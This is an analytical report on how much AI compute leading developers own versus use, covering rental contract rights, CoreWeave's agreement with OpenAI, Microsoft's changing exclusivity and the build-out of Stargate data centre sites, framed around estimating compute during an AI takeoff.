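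Chips that a parent company rents out can be counted twice. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its Memphis sites. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. SpaceX still owns all 1.4 million, but SpaceXAI can use only about 1.1 million. Crediting SpaceXAI with the full amount and Anthropic with Colossus 1 would count 280,000 H100e twice. For the same reason, Epoch AI excludes the TPUs that Google rents to Anthropic from DeepMind's total.

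A developer's share also depends on which world total it is divided by. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, some were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. There is little evidence on the delay. CoreWeave said it needed about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, while overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems by months.

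The table gives shares of the 20 million chips sold for both counts, so that the two can be compared. It also gives each developer's share of the 16 million chips running. The ownership figures for Google and Meta cover each whole company.

| Developer | Owned, H100e | Share of chips sold | Used, H100e (90% interval) | Share of chips sold | Share of chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | close to zero | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 8.7% | 11% |
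| Google DeepMind | 5.0 million | 25% | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 7.9% | 10% |
| Anthropic | almost none | close to zero | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 6.0% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 million | 12% | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 5.0% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 3% | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | 3.2% | 4% |
| All five | 7.8 million | 39% | 6.1 million | 31% | 38% |

Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company. OpenAI is the largest user, with under a tenth of the chips sold, or about a ninth of those running. Its lead over DeepMind is much smaller than the uncertainty in either developer's figure, but its lead over Anthropic is fairly secure.

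The five labs together used a minority of the world's compute, even if installation takes two quarters. With that delay, only 12 million H100e would have been running, and the labs would have had about 5.7 million of them, or 47%. The longer delay lowers the labs' total too, because it reduces the number of chips that Google and Meta had in use.

Nobody has fully accounted for the rest. About 1.8 million H100e of Google's running chips and 0.8 million of Meta's were used outside the companies' AI labs, for example to run recommendation systems or serve Google's cloud customers. Anthropic is one of those customers, so some of Google's chips are already counted in Anthropic's row. Epoch AI suggests that much of the remainder is used by smaller developers of language models, companies running freely downloadable models, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics.

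### What changed during 2026

The estimates of who uses the chips end in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows no update to them since September 2026. Evidence for 2026 comes from spending, power forecasts and individual sites.

In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman put the company's 2026 compute budget at $50 billion, about three times its 2025 spending. Some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch AI took this to suggest roughly a fourfold rise in compute, which would bring OpenAI to about 7 million H100e. Reaching the same power would be a larger increase for Anthropic, which started from 1.4 gigawatts.

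The world's stock grew more slowly, increasing 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled over 2026 while the world's grew at that rate, OpenAI's share of all chips sold would rise from 8.7% to about 13%. If the world's compute tripled, as it did in 2025, the share would be about 12%.

Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The easily identified new chips include about 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 and about 200,000 added at the Indiana campus in the first half of the year. Those two additions alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.7 million H100e by mid-2026, not counting any chips from Colossus 2 or other suppliers.

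Spending has become a poorer guide to compute, however, because prices have risen. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% during the year. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October. If they are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as seems likely, they equal about 280,000 H100e and cost about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than twice the $1.70 implied by OpenAI's bills for 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter spending would pay for about 2.7 million H100e at $1.70 an hour, but only about 1 million at $4.50. Most of Anthropic's chips probably cost much less than SpaceX's, but its spending alone is not enough to narrow the range much further.

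Google's supply is growing fast too. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's fleet nine months earlier. It is unclear how many reached DeepMind, because some of Broadcom's TPUs are for Anthropic and Google expected just over half of its own AI compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. Epoch AI expects SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, but SpaceX now rents some of its chips to Google, Anthropic and a smaller developer, Reflection AI.

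The leading developers cannot increase their compute faster than the rest of the world for long. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip makers increased production. For them to keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would then have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

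## What rights a compute contract gives the customer

A rental contract divides control of a chip between its owner and the customer. A developer may be free to run any job on a rented chip but have no right to lend it to a partner or keep it after the contract ends. Counting each chip once by owner and once by user leaves out this division. A takeoff estimate therefore depends on which rights the developer has and how long it keeps them.

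### Seven separate rights

- To use the chips: the developer can run jobs on an agreed amount of hardware.
- To choose the work: the developer decides whether the chips train models, run experiments or answer customers' requests.
- To shut others out: nobody else, including the owner, can use the chips in the meantime.
- To move or resell capacity: the developer can shift to another site, or let another company use what it does not need.
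- To see what runs: whoever has this right can learn a good deal about a rival's research.
- To set the price on renewal.
- To end the arrangement, and to decide how much notice to give.

A company that buys its chips outright and runs them itself has all seven rights. A renter has the rights its contract grants, and the owner keeps the rest.

Economists define ownership in much the same way. No contract can cover everything that might happen, and in *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm*, Oliver Hart argues that the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. The owner has the "residual rights of control" and may use the asset in any way that a contract, custom or law does not rule out. Hart's example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. If the companies' contract did not set the speed of the production line, whoever owned Fisher's plant would choose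 it.

Sanford Grossman and Hart developed the idea in a 1986 paper. Hart and Moore then asked, in *Property rights and the nature of the firm* (1990), what a company gains by buying a supplier instead of buying its services. The owner of a firm can dismiss any worker and keep the machines, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm, and so loses the machines too. A developer whose cloud company keeps letting its racks overheat can complain, claim compensation or leave, but it cannot replace the engineers and keep the chips.

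The hold-up problem arises when one side has invested and the other can reopen the terms. Suppose a developer adapts its software to one cloud company's chips, which are then worth $1 billion a year to it. Another company's chips would be worth only $700 million a year, because the developer would have to redo much of the work. Both companies charge $600 million a year. The developer gains $400 million a year by staying and would gain $100 million by leaving, so its cloud company can raise its price by almost $300 million a year and still keep the developer as a customer. A developer that foresees this will adapt its software less thoroughly, insist on a long contract at a fixed price, or buy the chips.

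### How well the theory fits AI chips

The example suits Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium better than Nvidia's GPUs. Many cloud companies rent out Nvidia chips, and software written for them runs with little change at any of these companies. A developer renting Nvidia chips can still face hold-up when chips are scarce, because it cannot leave if no other company has 100,000 free. The rise in GPU rental prices during 2026 would have hurt any developer whose contract came up for renewal.

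The cloud company also takes a risk, because it must buy the chips before most of the rent arrives. The data centre company IREN agreed to buy GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion and rent the GPUs to Microsoft for five years for about $9.7 billion (IREN, 2025). If Microsoft could demand a lower price once the chips were in place, IREN would still owe Dell. Microsoft therefore pays 20% in advance, about $1.9 billion, which covers a third of the equipment's price. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity*, this money counts towards Microsoft's bills only after the second year of service, which gives Microsoft a reason to stay.

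CoreWeave has a different kind of protection, because Nvidia has agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused until 2032 (Bloomberg, *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion*, 2025). The contract's $6.3 billion value is about a tenth of the $60.7 billion of contracted revenue that CoreWeave still expected at the end of 2025, so it would soften the loss of a mid-sized customer but not of several large ones.

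The theory's main prediction, that ownership matters in situations the contract doesn't cover, holds up well. It also implies that ownership matters less while a detailed contract is in force. If a takeoff made chips worth ten times their rent, a developer with a fixed price and several years left on its contract would get most of the gain. The owner would regain its advantage at renewal, when it could charge the new price.

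Bengt Holmström's *The Firm as a Subeconomy* criticises the Hart–Moore model because, taken literally, it explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. His answer is that control over physical assets brings control over the contracts people can make about them. This describes a cloud company well, since it has little say over a chip during a long rental but decides who can rent it next and on what terms.

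### Five kinds of agreement

Compute agreements range from a right to use whatever chips are available that day to full ownership. The contract lengths below are typical, but individual deals vary.

| Agreement | Usual length | How it ends | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | Hours to months, with no fixed term | The customer stops at any time, and the owner promises little about tomorrow | Cloud company |
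| Reserved capacity | Months to about three years | At expiry, or earlier after a serious breach | Cloud company |
| Dedicated cluster under take-or-pay | About five years | At expiry, or earlier after a serious breach, with the customer liable for much of the remaining rent | Cloud company, often in a building it leases |
| Chip lease in a leased building | About five years for the chips, ten or more for the building | At expiry or on default | A company that the developer pays to run them |
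| Outright purchase | The life of the chips | When the owner sells or scraps them | The owner or its contractor |

On-demand customers pay for what they use. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, lets CoreWeave change its on-demand prices at any time. Trial customers can have even weaker rights. The terms for ARENA, CoreWeave's service for testing workloads, grant a right that is "limited, revocable, non-exclusive, non-transferable". A forecaster should count on-demand chips as part of a developer's compute today, but not assume the developer will still have them next month.

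A reservation also gives the customer the right to exclude other users. CoreWeave's contracts define a reservation as exclusive use of a specified amount and type of computing equipment, which may be a few racks in a data hall that also serves other customers. The customer usually pays for the reserved period even if the chips sit idle.

The next step up is a take-or-pay contract, in which a cloud company equips a whole cluster for one customer, which promises to pay for years whether or not it uses the chips. These contracts are CoreWeave's main business. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its committed contracts last about five years on average, up from four a year earlier. OpenAI committed up to $6.5 billion until May 2031 in one order, and Meta up to $14.2 billion until December 2031 in another. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in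 compute*, put Anthropic's cloud commitments at no less than $475 billion, much of it payable regardless of use.

Take-or-pay terms commit the customer to paying, but whether the owner can end the contract early depends on the exit terms. Even a contract worth billions can let either side leave on short notice, as one between SpaceX and a customer does. The customer also relies on companies with which it has no contract. CoreWeave runs its machines mostly in buildings that belong to others, and it warns in its annual report that a landlord could end a lease, shut a site or go bankrupt.

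A developer that leases chips directly has a stronger position than a cloud customer because it can, in principle, replace the company that runs them. Anthropic leases TPUs this way, but Fluidstack, which runs them, also holds the lease on the building. To replace Fluidstack, Anthropic would need either the landlord's cooperation or another building with enough power. Leasing also brings more risk, because leases used to finance equipment commonly require the customer to keep paying even if the machines break down, whereas a cloud customer normally stops paying for a service it does not receive.

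Outright purchase gives the buyer every right the law allows, but only after delivery. Perkins Coie's *Key Considerations in Procurement Agreements* (2025), a law firm's slides for data centre buyers, explains that the parties choose when legal ownership passes, and that a buyer who wants extra rights if delivery is late must make timing an essential term. Until delivery, the buyer waits in the same queue as other customers. Afterwards, no supplier can end the arrangement, but the owner bears the loss if a better chip makes its chips obsolete.

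### CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, clause by clause

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, dated May 2025, sets the general terms. Separate order forms set the quantity of chips, the prices and the dates, and they override the general terms if the two conflict. CoreWeave filed the agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission without the order forms and blacked out some passages, including most notice periods. Several terms in CoreWeave's agreement with Meta, signed 17 months earlier, are weaker for the customer.

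**Use and choice of work.** OpenAI may use the machines for its own business and its affiliates', which includes serving their customers. The published text does not separate research from serving customers, so OpenAI appears free to switch between them without asking. If OpenAI broke the law or CoreWeave's acceptable use policy, CoreWeave could not end the contract for that reason. It could only make OpenAI cover the cost of third-party claims. This is a notable concession, since misuse is one of the easiest grounds for a cloud company to cite when it wants a customer to leave.

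**Changes to the hardware.** CoreWeave may replace equipment with something equivalent, but it needs OpenAI's written consent to change the agreed technical specifications. Under Meta's agreement, CoreWeave only has to make reasonable efforts to notify Meta before changing or removing a feature.

**Resale.** OpenAI may not rent or resell the service to another company unless CoreWeave agrees, so it cannot hand spare machines to a partner on its own. It can still sell access to ChatGPT running on these machines. The restriction hardly matters for a takeoff, when a developer would want more chips for itself.

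CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI bars it from looking at OpenAI's data except in limited circumstances, such as a legal demand. It may record uptime, error rates and how much of the capacity is in use. CoreWeave would therefore know that the cluster was busy but not which models were running, although a sudden change in usage might be a clue. With Meta, CoreWeave kept a broader right to monitor use and compile statistics for its own business purposes, provided the statistics do not identify Meta or contain its data.

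The general terms contain no delivery dates or penalties for lateness, which presumably appear in the order forms. Other deals suggest what those forms might contain. Meta's $14.2 billion commitment depends on CoreWeave meeting delivery and availability requirements, according to the filing quoted in TipRanks' *CoreWeave says Meta initially committed to pay up to $14.2B*. In Microsoft's contract with the neocloud Nebius, the remedy for late delivery is service credits or the right to cancel individual batches of capacity, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026).

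These remedies save the customer money but do not supply the missing chips. Fortune (2025) reported that when a building contractor fell behind schedule in 2025, CoreWeave's customer accepted later delivery and a later end date, and the contract kept its full value. That was commercially fair. But if a takeoff had begun during the delay, the customer would have been short of compute when it needed it most, and extra months at the end of the contract might not have made up for it.

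**Suspension.** CoreWeave may interrupt OpenAI's service only to obey a law enforcement order or a regulator's binding demand, for outages both sides have agreed to, because of events beyond its control, or if OpenAI leaves undisputed bills unpaid after a warning. Unless the reason is unpaid bills, CoreWeave must use its best efforts to restore the service, and OpenAI generally does not pay in the meantime. Meta's agreement gives CoreWeave more discretion, allowing it to limit access at its sole discretion for emergency maintenance or to protect its network.

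Under its contract with CoreWeave, OpenAI may cancel an affected order and recover unused prepayments if an event beyond a company's control, such as a war, pandemic, power failure or government restriction, lasts 30 days in a row. The clause does not give CoreWeave a matching right to cancel.

**Breach and termination.** Either side may end the agreement if the other becomes insolvent, or commits a serious breach and does not fix it within a set period. The published text gives neither side a right to end the agreement without cause, although CoreWeave blacked out part of the termination clause. After termination, CoreWeave must keep providing the service for a transition period as long as OpenAI pays. CoreWeave also blacked out the length of that period, but it must give at least two weeks' notice of the final date.

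CoreWeave may only then sell the servers or configure them for someone else. It must try hard to do so and deduct the proceeds from what OpenAI still owes. If Meta's agreement ended through Meta's fault, Meta would owe the remaining fees on all its orders, less any resale income, and CoreWeave could reassign the servers as soon as the period for fixing the breach had passed. Under the agreement, Meta has no "right, title or interest" in the machines.

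**Assignment.** Neither OpenAI nor CoreWeave may transfer the contract without the other's consent, except to an affiliate or as part of a merger or the sale of the business. Transfers do happen for financing. CoreWeave assigned part of an earlier OpenAI contract, from March 2025, to a co-borrower, according to a CoreWeave loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. CoreWeave borrows against its contracts and equipment, so if it failed, its lenders would have a claim on the machines and OpenAI would not. The lenders would probably want to keep OpenAI as a customer, because its rent repays the loan.

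A rival developer that bought CoreWeave would also inherit its duties to OpenAI. OpenAI seems to have some power to object. The agreement requires OpenAI not to withhold consent to a change of control unreasonably, but a blacked-out passage just before this may limit when consent is necessary. Meta may leave if a direct competitor buys CoreWeave. Leaving would keep Meta's work away from a rival, but Meta would lose the chips, so the right is of little use to a developer that can't get computing power elsewhere.

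**Remedies.** The agreement caps what each side can recover from the other, at a figure CoreWeave redacted, and generally excludes lost revenue. Neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but that exception may not cover an owner that deliberately took its chips back. New York law governs the contract, and in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), the state's highest court interpreted a similar exception for "willful acts" to exclude a company that broke its contract only out of financial self-interest. An owner that took its chips back for financial gain might therefore owe OpenAI no more than the cap.

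OpenAI could also ask a court to order CoreWeave to perform the contract. Courts sometimes do this, and Perkins Coie cites a case in which one ordered a supplier to keep delivering at the contract price. But that case was about goods, and a judge might treat a cloud service differently.

OpenAI has nearly all the rights that matter during the contract. It can choose what the machines run, keep others off them and keep its research private, and CoreWeave has few lawful ways to withdraw. CoreWeave keeps physical control of the machines and, unless an order form gives OpenAI an option to renew, can set the price when the term ends.

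### Placing a deal on the scale

The questions below place a deal among the five kinds of agreement.

1. Are the chips running? If not, count them only from a realistic delivery date.
2. Does the developer have exclusive use of an agreed amount? If not, the deal is on-demand rental.
3. Can the owner leave without a breach by the developer? If so, treat the chips as on-demand from the earliest date on which the owner could take them back, however long the contract is.
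4. How much of the fixed term is left, and must the developer pay whether or not it uses the chips? A shorter commitment to part of a site is reserved capacity. A commitment of around five years to a whole cluster is take-or-pay.
5. Could the developer replace the company that runs the machines and keep the chips? If so, it has at least a chip lease.
6. Would the developer still have the chips after every contract had ended? If so, it owns them.
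7. For any of these, does the contract limit the kind of work, and who could take the chips if the developer missed a payment?

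## OpenAI's compute: Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Stargate

OpenAI had the largest fleet of any AI developer at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100e, and rented nearly all of it. The published CoreWeave agreement covers only a small part of that fleet. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI are worth $22.4 billion, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026). That is about 3% of the $730.4 billion in signed compute contracts that AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted for OpenAI. OpenAI has no public filing of its own, and most of the $730.4 billion has no disclosed cancellation terms. Forecasters have to work out OpenAI's rights under the other 97% from announcements, suppliers' accounts and satellite images.

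### How Microsoft gave up its exclusive position

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Under that arrangement, OpenAI's compute could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build. When the arrangement ended, heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft* noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained several times about a lack of capacity.

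Microsoft (2025) announced in January that it had replaced its exclusivity over OpenAI's new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to let Microsoft supply any new capacity before getting it from another provider. Microsoft could still take any deal it wanted, but it could no longer keep OpenAI short of chips by declining to build. It also approved OpenAI's plan to build extra capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". OpenAI's API, which gives other companies' software access to its models, still ran only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. CoreWeave's first contract with OpenAI and the early Stargate sites date from this period, so Microsoft either declined to supply that capacity or had already approved it.

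In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which left OpenAI free to choose its suppliers, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft (2025) did not say over how many years. Microsoft also extended its licence to OpenAI's models and products to 2032 and gained the right to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) without OpenAI. It held about 27% of OpenAI after the deal.

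Under the October terms, Microsoft's exclusive right to host the API and the revenue-sharing agreement would both last only until OpenAI declared that it had built AGI and a panel of independent experts agreed. A takeoff could therefore have ended both arrangements while it was still happening.

The April 2026 amendment ended the API exclusivity outright and fixed the payments to Microsoft through 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI could now serve all its products from any cloud. Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google Cloud.

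| Stage | Who could supply new compute | Where OpenAI could sell its models | Microsoft's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Microsoft | API on Azure only | Models and other technology |
| January 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal | API on Azure only | Same, through 2030 |
| October 2025 | Anyone | API on Azure only, until AGI | Exclusive; models and products to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Anyone, with Microsoft as "primary cloud partner" | Any cloud, though products normally appear on Azure first | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |

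All of these changes concern new capacity, sales and licences. None of Microsoft's three statements mentions a right for Microsoft to recall chips that OpenAI is already using, or for OpenAI to keep them after the contract ends.

Most cloud companies that took chips back from a developer would get only the hardware, but Microsoft's licence would also let it run OpenAI's models on them. Under the October terms, Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The April statement does not mention those research rights.

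### Who does what at Abilene

Stargate is the name of both a company and a set of building projects. The company is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. According to gentic.news, the partners announced it in January 2025 and planned to spend $500 billion by 2029. OpenAI also calls its large US data centre projects Stargate sites, but heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that work on them was apparently taking place outside the joint venture. OpenAI's stake in the venture therefore does not make it a part-owner of the campus at Abilene, Texas.

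A different company handles almost every part of the Abilene site. Lancium, an energy company, developed the campus that includes it, and Crusoe built the eight buildings. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, among the partners. Oracle leases the buildings for 15 years, buys the Nvidia chips, runs them as part of its own cloud and rents the computing capacity to OpenAI.

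OpenAI's accounts show that it owns little of this compute. Its capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $46 million, according to financial statements described in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. Epoch AI puts the cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, which would take OpenAI about 170 years to pay at that rate. At the end of March, OpenAI had no debt, less than $750 million of lease liabilities and about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute.

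After Stargate was announced in January 2025, OpenAI staff travelled the country looking for sites, and executives discussed a separate company that would build data centres and lease them to OpenAI. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that they dropped the idea because OpenAI would have paid a large premium to borrow, and lenders preferred a lease in Oracle's name. OpenAI had neither an investment-grade credit rating nor positive cash flow, and its executives called selling shares the most expensive way to pay for data centres (Newsio, 2025).

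Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion. PitchBook calculates that OpenAI owes $60 billion a year for about five years starting in 2027, and that this annual payment is more than the net revenue OpenAI expected for 2027. At the roughly $1.70 per H100e-hour that OpenAI paid in 2025, $60 billion a year would rent about 4 million H100e. Abilene would supply about a quarter of that, and the rest would have to come from sites that Oracle's partners are still building.

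Oracle has to buy most of the chips before OpenAI pays for them. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its 2026 financial year and planned to raise about $40 billion more in the next. On 20 November 2026 it declared the OpenAI contract fully funded, counting its November share and bond sales and loans from its vendors (EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026)). It called any report to the contrary "incorrect and wrong" (Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026)). This is Oracle's own assurance and covers only funding, while problems with permits and power now threaten several of the sites.

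By mid-2026, some of Oracle's AI customers had prepaid for chips or supplied their own, worth $75 billion in total. OpenAI may have prepaid for some of these chips, but its capital spending is far too small for it to have bought many.

### Announced gigawatts and running ones

In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more sites and promised to secure the full 10 gigawatts and $500 billion by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2025). At the time, one building at Abilene was starting up, with 103 megawatts of IT power, according to the timeline in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Press reports easily confused plans with working machines. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025), for example, described Abilene as operational and able to deliver 5.5 gigawatts, which was probably the planned capacity of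 other sites.

More careful counts were also too high. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were working. Five days later, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational, which is enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI now dates the opening of the third and fourth to late May. On 10 September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings, with 618 megawatts. There is only an estimate for the last two. Epoch AI assumes that both were running by 1 November, because Building 8 looked about as far along in March as Building 3 had seven months before it opened.

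If that is right, Abilene is complete, with 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.02 million H100e. About 255,000 of those were already running at the end of 2025. The other 764,000 would bring OpenAI to about 2.5 million H100e, not counting new chips from anyone else.

The outside forecasts that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026 look high, though they could still be right. OpenAI started from 1.9 gigawatts, so it needed 3 to 4 more. Abilene supplied about 0.6, and no other Stargate site was running by mid-November. To meet the forecasts, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Amazon and the smaller suppliers would have had to add at least four times as much as Abilene did.

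The table lists the seven sites in Epoch AI's April survey. The power figures include cooling and other overhead, so Abilene's 824 megawatts of IT power appear as 1.2 gigawatts.

| Site | Planned gigawatts | Planned owner of the chips | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Oracle | Running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Oracle | Under construction, power permit granted in November |
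| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Oracle | Under construction, with gas supply in doubt |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SoftBank | Under construction, due to earn its first rent in late 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Oracle | Waiting for a grid permit in October |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Oracle | Foundations in April |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | SoftBank | Some land cleared in April |

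Abilene accounts for about an eighth of the seven sites' planned power but only about a twentieth of their planned compute, because later sites should get newer chips that do more computation per watt. Epoch AI estimated that the seven sites together could power the equivalent of 20 million H100s.

Most of the delays concern electricity. Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that Texas approved 620 gas engines for the Shackelford County site on 19 November, replacing a permit for less than half the megawatts the campus needs. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, said during her campaign that she would pause all data centre permits until new guardrails were in place. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reported a SemiAnalysis estimate that gas supply could delay the New Mexico site by a year or two. In October it reported that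 the Wisconsin site might miss its planned start in the second half of 2027. OpenAI was discussing lower expectations for its 2027 capacity after the November elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

Plans can also move to another company. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided in early 2026 to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then made a deal with Crusoe for the 900 megawatts next door.

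Abilene's first building took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* rated its construction the fastest it had measured, but rated later Stargate sites slower than competitors'. So if a takeoff lasts less than a year, the only new capacity worth counting is in buildings whose walls are already up when it starts.

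### CoreWeave, Amazon and Cerebras

CoreWeave signed its first contract with OpenAI, for $11.9 billion, in March 2025. An order that runs to May 2031 added as much as $6.5 billion. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave total $22.4 billion, which implies about $4 billion more. Spread over five years, the total is roughly $4.5 billion a year, enough for about 300,000 H100e at OpenAI's average price for 2025.

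OpenAI's commitment to Amazon has grown faster. BTW Media's *OpenAI IPO turns compute procurement into a market test* lists the original $38 billion contract, while PitchBook put the total at $138 billion in late April 2026. OpenAI also agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips, so Amazon could more easily demand better terms later than if OpenAI rented Nvidia chips.

Cerebras makes unusually large chips that let models answer users' requests quickly. In January 2026 it agreed to provide OpenAI with 750 megawatts in stages through 2028, in data centres that Cerebras runs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the price above $10 billion, and Cerebras's filing in April put it above $20 billion, with room to expand to 2 gigawatts (Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*). OpenAI wants these chips for running models. In a takeoff they could run AI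 researchers, but their capacity would be a poor guide to how many training experiments OpenAI could do.

Published totals for OpenAI's commitments differ mainly because they include different deals. Oracle's $300 billion, Microsoft's $250 billion, Amazon's $138 billion, CoreWeave's $22.4 billion and Cerebras's $20 billion add up to AIStockWire's total of $730.4 billion. PitchBook's total is over $1.15 trillion because it also counts chip deals with Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, though someone must still pay for those chips and house them. OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, according to BTW Media. Either much of the contracted spending falls after 2030, or OpenAI does not expect to use all of the contracts.

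### Sites that OpenAI leases itself

In 2026 OpenAI began leasing buildings in its own name. In January it leased the 1.2-gigawatt Milam County site from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (OpenAI, 2026). In August it signed a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of IT power at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate the Ohio data centre. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and will pay only as finished capacity becomes available (OpenAI, 2026).

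These leases cover buildings and power but not chips. SB Energy's November filing for a stock market listing, summarised in Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), describes data centres that are ready up to the racks, where customers install their own servers. OpenAI must therefore buy chips, lease them or find a company to supply them. Epoch AI expected SoftBank to own the hardware at Milam County, based on announcements from 2025. OpenAI and Nvidia had also discussed a lease of Nvidia's chips, according to Gardizy and Muppidi's *In OpenAI Megadeal, Nvidia Discusses a New Business Model*. Such a lease would give OpenAI more control than it has at Abilene.

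In Ohio, Nvidia plays part of the role that Oracle plays in Texas. It is supporting SB Energy's credit for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on the rest, and in return it is the site's only chip supplier (SB Energy, 2026). OpenAI therefore cannot use AMD's chips at the site, or those it designed with Broadcom, even if they turn out cheaper. If OpenAI drops the lease and nobody else wants the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover SB Energy's losses, up to $105 billion (Deutscher, 2026, in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

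OpenAI also owns part of its landlord, SB Energy, in which it and SoftBank invested $1 billion in January. OpenAI has rights to buy more shares, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports. SB Energy warns investors that it depends substantially on OpenAI, so each company has some influence over the other.

None of this provides compute yet. In mid-November, SB Energy had no data centre in operation and had not started building in Ohio. The Ohio campus also needs a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant, which had neither financing nor a construction contract in September, according to Latitude Media (2026).

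### How far OpenAI controls the fleet

The table places each supplier on the scale of agreements, as far as public information allows.

| Supplier | Contract value | Owner of the chips | Closest type of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | Oracle | Dedicated cluster under take-or-pay |
| Microsoft | $250 billion, plus earlier commitments | Microsoft or neoclouds it rents from | Probably take-or-pay |
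| Amazon | $138 billion | Amazon | Probably take-or-pay |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | CoreWeave | Dedicated cluster under take-or-pay |
| Cerebras | over $20 billion | Probably Cerebras | Dedicated cluster |
| SB Energy | Most of a $439 billion backlog | Undecided, or not public | Building lease without chips |

OpenAI appears able to use almost all of the running capacity covered in this section, though it owns almost none of it. For a takeoff that began in early 2027, it would be reasonable to credit OpenAI with the 2.5 million or so H100e it can already use, with some allowance for the unpublished terms of the Microsoft and Oracle contracts. The 19 million H100e planned for unfinished Stargate sites should count only from each building's likely opening date.

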